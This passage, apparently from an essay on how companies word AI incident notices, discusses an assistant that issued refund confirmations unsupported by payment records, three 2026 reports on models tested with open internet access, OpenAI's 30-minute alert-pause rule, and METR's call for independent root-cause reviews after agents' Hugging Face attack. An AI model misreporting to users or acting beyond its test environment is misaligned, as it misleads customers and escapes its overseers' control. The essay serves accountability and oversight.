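The plain description "tends to say whatever will keep a customer from writing back" breaks the rule about verbs because it describes the assistant as if it had an aim. An operational version, "The system generated refund confirmations that did not match payment records," is accurate and would suit a contract, but it covers only the failure already found. A longer version could say that the system generates unsupported statements more often when such statements reduce the number of replies. An engineer could draw the same prediction from this as from the plain description, but most customers would not understand it. The longer version may be worth the trouble in a law,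 where a vague verb can create a loophole, but the plain description is better in a public notice, as long as the company's decision follows it.

A writer could also follow the rule about verbs and still name nobody, as happens in the vaguest repair descriptions. Requiring writers to name each party does far more for accountability and works equally well with either kind of verb.

The three reports from the summer of 2026 come closer to this standard than most notices, but they differ in how clearly they identify who made the decisions. AISI's is the most direct. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Anthropic traces its open connection to a misunderstanding with its contractor but does not say who should have checked it. OpenAI says it did not extend its usual safeguards to all internal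 tests and the staff on call let a suspicious run continue. It does not say who decided that the model most capable of hacking could be tested without those safeguards, or why this seemed reasonable.

OpenAI's new rule about alerts is much easier to check. Staff on call have 30 minutes after receiving a severe alert to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the people who looked at the agents' activity on 27 June would have been expected to pause the test by default, instead of needing a reason to stop it.

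Somebody outside the company should judge whether such changes deal with the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address it. METR's first review of the Hugging Face attack, carried out with Redwood Research, could not do this. Greenblatt explains that, under the agreement with OpenAI, the reviewers examined what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not the safeguards or the planned fixes.
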